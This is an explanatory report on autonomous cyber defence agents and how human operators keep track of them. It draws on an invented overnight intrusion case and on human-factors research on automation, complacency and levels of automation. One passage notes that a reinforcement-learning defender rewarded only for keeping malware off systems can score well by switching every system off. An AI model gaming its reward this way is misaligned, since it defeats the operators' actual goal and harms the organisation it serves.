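# Human-machine teaming in autonomous cyber defence: how operators keep track of what an automated engagement has done

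## Automated cyber defence and the operator's job

Automated cyber defence uses software to detect and act against attacks on computer networks with little or no human help. A simple example is an antivirus program that quarantines any file on a list of known threats. More complex systems use agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal, in this case defending a network. A semi-autonomous agent takes some of those actions alone and leaves others for a person to decide. This division of labour is usually called human-machine teaming, a term that also covers how the person learns what the machine has done.

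The main reason to automate is speed. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations that run essential services, cites one security firm's estimate that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of the intrusions that another firm investigated, the time to data theft was 72 minutes. Attackers have also begun to use agents. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes numerous incidents in which intruders used tools driven by large language models to automate stages of an attack on American government bodies and critical infrastructure. According to CISA, these attacks are faster and have more victims, but they use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as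 before.

A defence that waits for a person to review and approve each step will often lose to an attack of this kind. But defensive actions also do damage by locking people out of their accounts and stopping services that customers use, and somebody at the organisation has to answer for that.

### From alert to recovery

Defenders can't watch a network directly, so they work from logs, which are time-stamped records that computers, programs and network devices write of their own activity. A log might show who signed in and from where, which program started, or which outside address a machine contacted. Even a modest organisation can generate millions of entries a day, so detection software searches them for patterns that tend to accompany attacks. When it finds one, it raises an alert, a notice that something may be wrong. Many alerts are false alarms because harmless activity can resemble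 an attack. For example, an employee signing in from a hotel abroad looks very similar in the log to a thief signing in from abroad.

Alerts go to the security operations centre, or SOC, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. A bank may staff its SOC around the clock. A smaller firm may have a single analyst on call at night, or may pay an outside company to monitor its systems.

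After detection, an analyst investigates by gathering the log entries around the alert and trying to establish whether an intruder is present, how they got in, and which machines and accounts they have touched. Containment limits the damage while the intruder is still active. Recovery removes whatever the intruder left behind, closes the way in, and returns systems to normal use. The stages overlap because an analyst often has to contain part of an intrusion before knowing its full extent, and containment may turn up new evidence.

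Four containment actions matter for what follows. Isolating a computer cuts its network connections, usually leaving one channel open so that the security software can still reach it. Disabling an account stops anyone from signing in with it. Blocking a domain prevents machines on the network from contacting a named internet address, such as one an intruder uses to send instructions. Ending a session signs out a user who has already signed in. This is separate from disabling the account because many systems check a password only at sign-in, so a person who is already signed in can keep working after the account is disabled. The FBI guide lists an account that stays signed in among the oversights that can make a defender miss the chance to act in time.

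### Two kinds of agent

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) is an early and detailed plan for an agent that could do this work. It came from a NATO research group that began in 2016. A reference architecture is a general layout that different builders can follow so that their products work together. In this one, the agent has five main functions: it senses its surroundings and identifies the current state of the system; plans and selects an action; executes the action; collaborates and negotiates with other agents; and learns from the outcome. Within execution, the design separates monitoring whether an action ran from monitoring its effect. That separation is as necessary in an office network as in a military one, since a command can run without error and change nothing.

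Kott and colleagues imagined a single military platform, such as a vehicle or a drone, with malicious software already on board and an enemy jamming its communications. No expert would be at hand, so the agent would have to act mostly alone. The group accepted that an action might "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data, and argued that commanders must weigh this risk against the harm the enemy would do if the agent did not act. In 2019, the group knew of no agent with these abilities.

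Since then, builders have taken two main approaches. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly tries an action, receives a number (the reward) for how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It trains in a simulated network, which researchers call a gym. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) surveyed this work for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute in London and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It highlights CybORG, an open gym from Australia's defence science agency that was used in a series of competitions known as the CAGE challenges.

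In the second CAGE challenge, a defending agent protected a network of thirteen computers, each either clean or in one of a few states of infection. The agent received 62 observations and had 158 possible actions for monitoring, cleaning infected machines and setting up decoys. The winning entry considered only 36 of those actions. Real networks are far larger. Lohn and colleagues give the example of ten computers with ten programs each and ten security settings per program, which produces a thousand possible actions. By the same arithmetic, a firm with 400 computers would have 40,000.

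Rewards are also hard to write. An agent whose only goal is to keep malicious software off every system can succeed by switching every system off. Agents trained in one simulated network also tend to struggle when the network or the attacker's tactics change slightly. They are difficult for the person in charge to follow, because they may settle on tactics that humans do not understand and they output only a choice from a menu of actions, without reasons.

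The other route starts from a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. A surrounding program gives the model an alert and a set of tools, such as a log search or a command that disables an account. The model writes out a next step, the program runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or a step needs approval. The model already has broad knowledge of attacks from its training text, so nobody has to simulate the firm's network first. The agent can also describe its work in ordinary sentences, which helps the operator, but the model generates that description too, and it may be wrong. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work by Britain's AI Security Institute and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists threat detection and system hardening among the defensive uses of such models.

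### What has reached live networks

In June 2023 Lohn and colleagues found that no organisation had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally, though this depends on how the term is defined. They reported that it meant "markedly different things to different people", who disagreed over which tasks the agent performs, what boundaries contain it, how far it may execute its own decisions, and what humans do. In their basic description, agents take over some of a human defender's tasks, protecting networks, detecting malicious activity and reacting to it, at the speed of digital attacks. These agents would have a broad scope and many possible actions but would be confined to the defended network. Automatic detection was already common by then, and in the research they reviewed, applications to detection outnumbered applications to response by five to one.

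Narrower agents have since gone into service. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports the July 2026 general release of an agent that contains threats to user accounts in Microsoft 365 and Google's office software without waiting for a person when confidence in the threat is high. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a team of agents in a large telecoms operator's core 5G network, where average detection and response times fell by 40% and human work fell by a factor of twelve. The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for bounded tasks, but neither system is the general-purpose defender envisioned in the CETaS and CSET study.

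Britain plans a much larger programme, Cyber Shield, under the NCSC (part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ) and the government's science and technology department. Ministers first mentioned it in April 2026. In May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, presented a blueprint for a national capability that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The fuller plan published in July had no timeline, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The plan pairs "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend them, and leaves both under the control of the organisations that own the systems.

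Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six functions for the plan, including explainable AI that organisations can rely on in live systems, secure communication between agents, sharing information about emerging threats, and automatically blocking known malicious domains across the country. The Record notes that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of weaknesses does not. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* explains that the agents will accordingly identify weaknesses and threats first and progress to automated remediation later. By November, NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) described the programme's aim as building agentic detection, analysis and response.

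Practitioners quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* welcomed the idea but doubted that it could be delivered. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio argued that old equipment and slow patching would keep most organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Michael Jepson, who leads a team that tests companies' defences, pointed out that many breaches begin with weak passwords and poor configuration, which an agent looking for technical flaws might never flag. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to the findings of a large automated scan, and whether anyone would act on them. His concern applies to any agent that produces results faster than people can take them in.

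Dave Chismon's NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* cites the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker loses very little if their agent crashes a server, but a defender's agent that does the same interrupts somebody's work, and whether that was worth it is seldom a technical question.

### An overnight intrusion

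In this invented case, a firm has 400 computers and one security analyst on call overnight. At 02:10 its defence agent detects someone using a stolen password. This is a common way in. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations started in one of four ways, including the misuse of valid accounts.

The agent investigates and begins to contain the intrusion while the analyst sleeps. By 02:50 it has taken seven actions.

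| Action | Number | State at 02:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 3 | Two confirmed; one failed because the laptop was offline |
| Disable an account | 2 | Both confirmed |
| Block a domain | 1 | Confirmed |
| End the intruder's sessions on a file server | 1 | Unconfirmed |

Five actions are "confirmed", meaning that a check of the affected system found the intended result. The agent has sent the command to end sessions on the file server but has no evidence that they ended, so the intruder may still be reading files there.

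The agent next proposes taking the payroll server offline, with wages due that morning. It may not do this alone, so it wakes the analyst and requests a decision. If the analyst agrees and the intruder was nowhere near payroll, the firm may miss its wage run unnecessarily. If the analyst refuses and the intruder does reach the server, the firm could lose the wages and its employees' personal details. By the FBI's figures, the analyst has little time to decide. Counting from 02:10, an intruder of average speed would have moved beyond the first system by 02:39, and one who took 72 minutes would have the firm's data at 03:22.

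### In, on and out of the loop

The analyst in this case is the operator, the person responsible for an automated defence tool while it works. The operator is as responsible for the two accounts the agent disabled while the operator was asleep as for the decision about payroll. An engagement is one episode of defensive work, from the event that starts it to its formal closure. This one began at 02:10 and will stay open until someone has dealt with the missing laptop and the file server, restored what the agent shut off, and closed the case.

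Designers of automated systems describe a person's role by its position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person is *in* the loop when the machine cannot act until that person decides. A person is *on* the loop when they supervise the machine as it acts and can stop or redirect it. A person is *out of* the loop when the machine acts without human involvement in the individual decision. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for an unintended failure, in which a supervisor who is supposed to be following events has lost track of them.

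A single engagement can involve all of these positions. The operator is in the loop for the payroll decision. For the seven earlier actions, the firm's procedures placed the operator on the loop, but the operator was asleep and therefore out of the loop. The labels thus describe individual actions at particular moments better than whole systems, and a firm that describes its agent as having "a human on the loop" has given little information about how the agent is supervised.

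Lohn and colleagues note that an agent that waits for approval at every step loses its speed advantage, but that some actions, such as stopping a service or wiping a user's computer, carry obvious risks. They add that people can still guide and adjust an agent during an engagement, because large files take time to copy and some attackers move slowly to avoid detection. US agencies now favour making some of the human decisions in advance. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 calls for advance authorization of containment (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). A day later, the FBI's director publicised the bureau's own programme, Countershift (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Countershift's guide advises organisations to decide beforehand which protections act automatically and who may act without waiting, and it holds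 people responsible for those choices. An operator may therefore have to answer for a decision that a colleague made months earlier.

### Knowing what is going on

To decide about payroll, the operator has to understand the situation. The standard account of this understanding, known as situation awareness, comes from the engineer Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), which divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements in the environment. Level 2 is comprehension of what they mean together, in light of the person's goals. Level 3 is projection, or anticipating what they will do in the near future. Endsley treated the decision itself as separate, since a person with good situation awareness can still choose badly and a person without it can choose well by luck.

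Much of the early work on situation awareness concerned pilots, who have instruments but can usually also look out of a window. A network operator at level 1 perceives only records, and an intruder can influence some of those. Someone in control of a computer can delete its logs or disable the program that sends them, and someone using a real employee's password produces entries that are accurate except for the identity of the user. Lohn and colleagues note that agents' observations in cybersecurity may likewise be partly hidden, or false because of an error or deliberate deception. A lack of entries is no more reliable, because a computer sends none if it is switched off or if an intruder has shut down its monitoring.

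The operator needs to perceive both what the intruder did and how the agent responded, and the two can be hard to tell apart in the logs. If an account suddenly stops working, the cause might be the intruder or the agent.

Comprehension, on the night in question, means working out what the seven results amount to. Five are successes, but the other two leave a laptop uncontained and a server where the intruder may still be active, so the operator can't judge the night by the success rate alone. The operator also has to understand why the agent proposed to shut down payroll. It may have found signs of the intruder on the payroll server, or it may be taking a precaution because the server is valuable and within reach. The right response to the proposal depends on which is true. An intruder can mislead the operator by drawing attention to one part of the network while working quietly in another.

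Projection covers both events that nobody controls and an opponent's choices. The missing laptop, still uncontained, will probably reconnect when its owner opens it in the morning. The wage run will start on schedule unless someone stops it. The intruder, who may have noticed that two accounts stopped working, could speed up, go quiet, or switch to a foothold that the agent has not found. The intruder may even want to disrupt payroll, in which case a defender who shuts off an important server on payday would be helping the attack.

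### What an agent owes its operator

Lohn and colleagues used 23 interviews with experts in government, industry, academia and law to identify six requirements for a trustworthy defence agent. Adaptability, security and transferability concern the agent's fitness for the job. It must cope with new threats, resist theft and tampering, and work in networks that differ from the one it trained in. The other three, observability, directability and auditability, concern the people around the agent. The requirements are expert opinions about systems that none of the interviewees had seen in operation at the time, so they are best read as a specification rather than as findings about what works.

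*Observability* means that the system gives operators data detailed enough for accurate, up-to-date situation awareness, along with measures of its own performance. In the overnight case, the operator would need to be able to see at 02:50 that the command to the file server is still unconfirmed.

*Directability* means that operators can redirect or terminate the system. If the operator halts the agent at 02:50, for example, the five confirmed actions stay in force, the third laptop stays uncontained, and nothing will check whether the sessions on the file server have ended. Directability is therefore of little use without observability, because an operator has to know what the agent was in the middle of doing to stop it safely.

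*Auditability* means that the system logs its decisions and the reasons for them, so that people can review them afterwards, even if events moved too fast to follow at the time. These records can also help to show that an action was lawful and proportionate. However, a fully auditable agent can still leave its operator not knowing what it has done, because the complete archive of an engagement might run to thousands of entries, too many to be much use to an operator who has just woken up.

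The NATO design contains a similar provision. Kott and colleagues wanted a remote controller, human or automated, to be able to "fully observe, direct, and modify" what the agent does, but conceded that the connection would often fail on a battlefield. At the firm with 400 computers, the connection works, but the operator's attention is limited. Forty minutes of events went unwatched, and the operator has to catch up on them before giving a sensible answer about the payroll server.

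## How operators lose track of an automated system

The operator in the overnight case slept through the engagement, but staying awake would have helped less than one might expect. People who watch a machine do a job often understand the situation less well than people who do the job themselves, and tend to be slower or less accurate when they have to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Most of the evidence comes from aircraft, industrial plants and laboratory tasks, so applying it to network defence takes some inference.

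### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the control of industrial plants, gives the classic account of this problem. Engineers automate a process partly because they regard its human operator as unreliable. They then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hard ones.

When a process is automated, the operator usually still has to monitor the system and take over, or call someone who can, if it goes wrong. Takeovers happen when the process is behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than someone who ran the process by hand.

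A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet expects the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. In the overnight case, an analyst who was awake could perhaps have re-examined the evidence for all seven actions in forty minutes, but would then have been doing the investigation that the firm bought the agent to do.

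### From doing to watching

When a person switches from acting to monitoring, attention is usually the first of several things they lose. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could watch a display on which little happened for only about half an hour before they started missing things. Plants therefore need automatic alarms to catch rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms stop working. Some managers tried to hold operators' attention by making them write down readings at intervals, but this doesn't work well because people can copy a number without noticing what it is.

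Operators also turn their attention to other things, though how much seems to depend on the setting. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings overall, though some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when a partly automated system was on. In a SOC, an analyst's attention would most obviously turn to the next alert.

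Even an operator who keeps watching an automated system takes in information passively. Bainbridge argued that an operator controlling a plant mostly remembers the results of earlier thinking rather than a list of readings, such as a prediction that the pressure will keep rising for some minutes and a decision about what to do when it does. This understanding takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

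The same difference could arise in network defence. An analyst who disables an account by hand has probably first found out whose it is, what it can reach and what will stop working without it. If an agent disables the account instead, the analyst can read that this was done, and that the result is confirmed, without having found out any of these things.

Operators also learn about a system by acting on it. Someone who opens a valve and watches the pressure learns how the plant responds, and may notice that it is responding oddly. An automatic controller makes the adjustment itself, which can hide a fault. If a pipe leaks slowly, the controller compensates by pumping harder, and the readings stay normal until it can pump no harder. Bainbridge called this camouflage and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A defence agent could camouflage an intrusion in a similar way. It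 might end an intruder's session, then end another when the intruder signs in again through a route the agent has not found. The record would show a series of successful actions while the intruder kept the same access.

Finally, operators lose skills they rarely use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also lose diagnostic knowledge, because people recall most easily what they use often. They acquire this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training,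 because they seldom have to intervene.

An operator's attention can lapse within half an hour, while skill takes much longer to erode. A better report from the agent may direct attention to the right place and restore some of the missing feedback, but it can't restore the operator's skill at investigating a file server by hand.

An accident near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how several of these losses can combine. Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, describes how the experienced crew of a Boeing 757 typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. In its database, R meant a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The pilots were busy with other tasks and took more than a minute to notice. They then spent several minutes working out what had happened while the aircraft continued to descend. They turned back towards their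 course and knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they understood how close they were to the terrain before the aircraft hit a mountain. Endsley diagnosed a loss of comprehension, the second of the three levels of situation awareness. The pilots had many of the relevant facts in front of them but could not put them together in time.

### What suffers when a machine decides

The Cali accident had many causes, so it cannot show how much of the confusion came from automation itself. Endsley and the engineer Esin Kiris had tried to isolate automation's effect in an experiment published in 1995. Participants planned routes for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying rules. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993), an earlier study of how to display a program's confidence, used a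 similar task. In one of that study's problems, a driver is running late and can use only four gallons of fuel. The fastest route takes 2 hours 10 minutes but needs 4.2 gallons; a second takes 20 minutes longer and needs 3.2 gallons; a third needs 3.0 gallons but takes more than three hours. The program gave the second route the highest probability, 63%.

The 1995 experiment varied how much control the participants had. At one extreme, they chose without help. In the intermediate conditions, the expert system gave advice, acted if the participant consented, or acted unless the participant vetoed its choice. At the other extreme, the expert system decided alone. It then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

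Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Awareness was worst under full automation, and keeping some control reduced the loss. Participants still perceived the relevant facts but had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris considered lapses of vigilance and changes in feedback as possible causes, but concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely one. The study's design gives that conclusion some support, because participants had no second task to distract them. The finding suggests that a cyber defence display could list every action correctly and still leave the operator unable to explain their overall effect.

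Later work complicated this result. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave 30 people a simulated control task, dividing the work between person and computer in several ways. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but this also slowed recovery if the computer failed. Situation awareness was higher when the computer selected among the options. Relieving people of a decision may sometimes free them to follow what is going on.

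### Performance as automation increases

Single experiments of this kind are small, and their results conflict. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when automation takes over later stages of a job, moving from gathering information to analysing it, then to selecting an action and carrying it out. It also rises when automation does more within a stage, for example by choosing one option instead of offering several.

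Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems within each study by degree of automation and by outcome, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step up, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
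| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation thus went with better routine work and worse performance when a person had to resume the task unaided. The results for workload and awareness are weaker. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and workload rose in two of the twelve studies. Awareness declined in five studies, was unaffected in four and improved in two. The 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris was among the clearest cases, at −0.84 for both awareness and performance after failure, with no effect on workload. All these figures measure how consistently the outcomes moved together, but not by how much, because the method discarded the size of each effect.

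Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it with software that guides surgeons during an operation (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA means degree of automation). With more automation, the surgeon should work faster and more accurately while the guidance is right, but have more trouble if it fails or is wrong.

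The trade-off looked much steeper where automation began to select actions. In the six studies that compared systems on either side of that point, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep an understanding they can use when the automation fails, and recommended keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters. They found no intermediate degree of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

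The figure of −0.90 calls for caution, though, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same group of researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible and agrees with what Bainbridge and Endsley argued about active work, but there is little evidence for its exact position.

The agent in the overnight case is well past that boundary. It selected and carried out seven actions without the operator, then asked the operator to approve the eighth, shutting down the payroll server. That request brings the operator back into selecting actions, but only for one decision, and the operator had no part in working out the background to it.

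### Complacency and automation bias

Operators also lose track of an automated system because they rely on it too much. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey examined two forms of this overreliance. One is complacency, which means checking an automated process too little to catch its failures. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and a long run of correct performance encourages it. If an agent has isolated the right laptop two hundred times, an analyst with other alerts to investigate has a good reason to spend less time checking the next one. But the analyst will then also spend less time checking when the agent is wrong.

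Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine did not point it out. An operator risks this by assuming that the intruder used only two accounts because the agent disabled only two. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. An operator would do this by approving the payroll shutdown because the agent proposed it, when the agent has misread the logs.

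Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. They argued that attention is central to both problems. Some people never look at the evidence against a machine's conclusion, while others look at it but don't take it in. Telling an analyst to be vigilant, or adding a second analyst to the shift, may therefore achieve less than a manager hopes. The result is also awkward for designers of automated aids, because the NASA report *Automation* notes that many workplaces adopted them explicitly to reduce human error.

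Checking everything isn't a satisfactory answer either. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their work. Refusing whatever the agent proposes doesn't avoid the problem, because an operator who reflexively refuses to shut down payroll uses no more evidence than one who reflexively approves it.

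### The objection from realistic work

The best-developed objection to the lumberjack effect comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in complex industrial settings. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* points out that only four of the 18 experiments in Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis used anyone other than students. One of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured awareness, and none of those found that it fell as automation increased. The study of air traffic controllers found no effect on any of the outcomes compared in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the trade-off may describe students who have learned a simple task in a few hours, but that designers have little reason to expect it among professionals.

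They also doubt that "more automation" is a useful description of complex systems. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines whose policies had defined levels of automation as a fixed hierarchy. Several airlines dropped those definitions because pilots use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations that do not form a single scale. A defence agent that isolates laptops on its own but asks an operator about servers is equally hard to place on such a scale.

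In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation did not have the expected effects on workload or performance after a failure.

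Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction, which concerns what happens when the support software itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the failure scenario, a valve in the plant did not close, but the software kept working, and working software could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a real difference. They argued that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. The crews' own ratings did point to more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

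In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the question remains open for complex work. Some recent writing is less cautious; Johnson (2025), for example, still presents the trade-offs as clear.

The argument about the valve matters for cyber defence because both kinds of failure can happen in one engagement. The file server is like the valve in that the command may not have worked, but the agent correctly lists it as unconfirmed. The nuclear study gives some reason to think that good automation can help a professional deal with this. If the agent had instead misidentified the intruder and proposed the payroll shutdown on that basis, the support itself would be at fault. Wickens and colleagues expect an operator to do badly in that case, which the nuclear study did not test.

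### What carries over to cyber defence

The rest of this section is inferred from other fields. The participants in the experiments above were mostly students, with some pilots, controllers and plant crews, and none was defending a network.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish automation, which does a narrow, well-defined job predictably, from autonomy, which can adapt to new situations and direct its own actions. Much of the classic research concerns automation. A pilot can learn most of what an autopilot does, but an agent driven by a large language model may handle two similar intrusions differently. An analyst therefore has less chance to learn what the agent normally does, and more need to find out why it acted as it did.

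Speed probably makes matters worse, because operators build a mental picture slowly and a fast system leaves them little time to do it. Parallel action adds to the difficulty. A pilot supervises one aircraft, but a cyber defence operator may have to supervise an agent that is isolating machines, disabling accounts and searching logs across a network at once, and these actions affect each other. For example, disabling an account could cut off a service that another part of the response depends on, and an operator who follows each action separately could miss this.

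The most important difference may be that cyber defence has an opponent. An intruder, unlike a leaking pipe, can choose to act when the analyst is most likely to be asleep. An intruder could also exploit complacency by setting off minor alerts that the agent handles correctly, so that the operator stops checking before the real attack begins. And if operators rely on the agent's conclusions instead of the evidence, an intruder who misleads the agent also misleads the operator.

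Other features of the work should help. The vigilance experiments used displays on which very little happened. Analysts in a busy SOC seldom have that problem, though they may well be overloaded. Analysts who still investigate some intrusions by hand also keep practising the skills they would need to take over from the automation. Logs last longer than a pilot's view of the instruments, so an operator who missed the first forty minutes can reconstruct at least part of them if the intruder has not altered the records. Many containment actions are also reversible. A firm can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop, although it can't always recover what it lost during the interruption.

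Some attacks also leave operators time to think. Bainbridge distinguished failures that develop within seconds, which need a reliable automatic response, from those that an operator can leave for several minutes while working out what is happening. Cyberattacks can be of either kind, and some take months to succeed. HermeticWiper, which attackers released on the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, was a fast one. It deletes the software a computer needs to start. Lohn and colleagues report that engineers analysed it and published ways to identify it within hours. This was remarkably quick, but too late for computers it had already wiped.

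If the intruder in the overnight case is stealing data and takes the 72 minutes given in the FBI guide, the operator has 32 minutes left at 02:50. That is about as long as the plant operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves to get a feel for the process before taking control. If the intruder is preparing to wipe the payroll server, the operator may have no time left.

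## Deciding which actions need a person

The agent in the overnight case took seven actions without approval and woke the operator about the eighth. Someone at the firm had decided in advance which actions needed approval, without knowing which server or night the rule would apply to. If too many actions need approval, the intruder will keep working while the agent waits for the operator to wake up, but if too few do, the agent may stop payroll before the operator knows about it.

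### Stages and levels of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages that designers can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the overnight case, the agent collected log entries, determined from them that a thief was using an employee's password, chose to disable the account, and sent the command. A more cautious firm could automate the first two stages and leave the rest to an analyst.

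Designers can also automate each stage to different degrees. The usual scale for choosing and acting has ten levels, and *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reproduces it in a study of drone operators.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2–4 | Offers every option (2), a few options (3) or one recommendation (4) |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
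| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8–9 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked (8) or only if it decides to (9) |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

One agent can work at several of these levels in a single night. The request about payroll is at level 5. The seven earlier actions are at level 7 if the agent reports each one to the operator, or level 8 if the operator has to ask.

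Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier advice to automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily, but to automate choosing and acting less where a mistake could do serious harm. This agrees with the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which the trade-off was steepest where automation began to select actions. In practice, though, the stages are hard to separate. An operator deciding what to do about the payroll server sees evidence that the agent collected and arranged according to its own analysis. If the agent missed the one log entry that clears the server, the operator will probably miss it too.

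### Approval beforehand or a veto afterwards

For most containment actions, a firm's practical choice is between level 5, where a person must approve the action first, and level 7, where a person can reverse it afterwards. Rebensky and colleagues compared these two arrangements, which they called consent and veto, with two in which the person did more of the work.

The analysis covered 41 participants, mostly young adults with little or no experience of drones. Each supervised four simulated drones that were photographing soldiers along possible routes for a convoy. Each soldier had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end the participant picked the route that seemed free of enemies. Participants completed four five-minute missions, one in each mode. In manual mode, the drones found soldiers but did not label them. In advice mode, they suggested a label. In consent mode,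 they filled in the label and waited for the participant to confirm or change it. In veto mode, they entered the label without waiting, and the participant could correct it later. The drones were right about 92% of the time, and participants knew to expect roughly one mistake in ten.

| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
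| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants did significantly better in consent and veto modes than in the other two, with less workload and stress. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of those three measures. However, participants corrected fewer of the drones' wrong labels as automation increased. They corrected the fewest in veto mode, where they also found the fewest of the soldiers that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues therefore preferred consent. The route choices add little to the argument because few people chose wrongly in any mode.

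The gap between advice and consent is more surprising, because the two modes were almost the same. In both, participants saw the drone's suggestion and had to confirm a label. The main difference was that in consent mode the menu was already set to the drone's suggestion, which reduced workload by about a tenth. How an agent prepares a request may therefore matter as much as its formal level of automation. For example, a request to shut down payroll could arrive with the commands ready to run, so that the operator can spend the time on the decision, but a ready-made answer is also easier to accept without thought.

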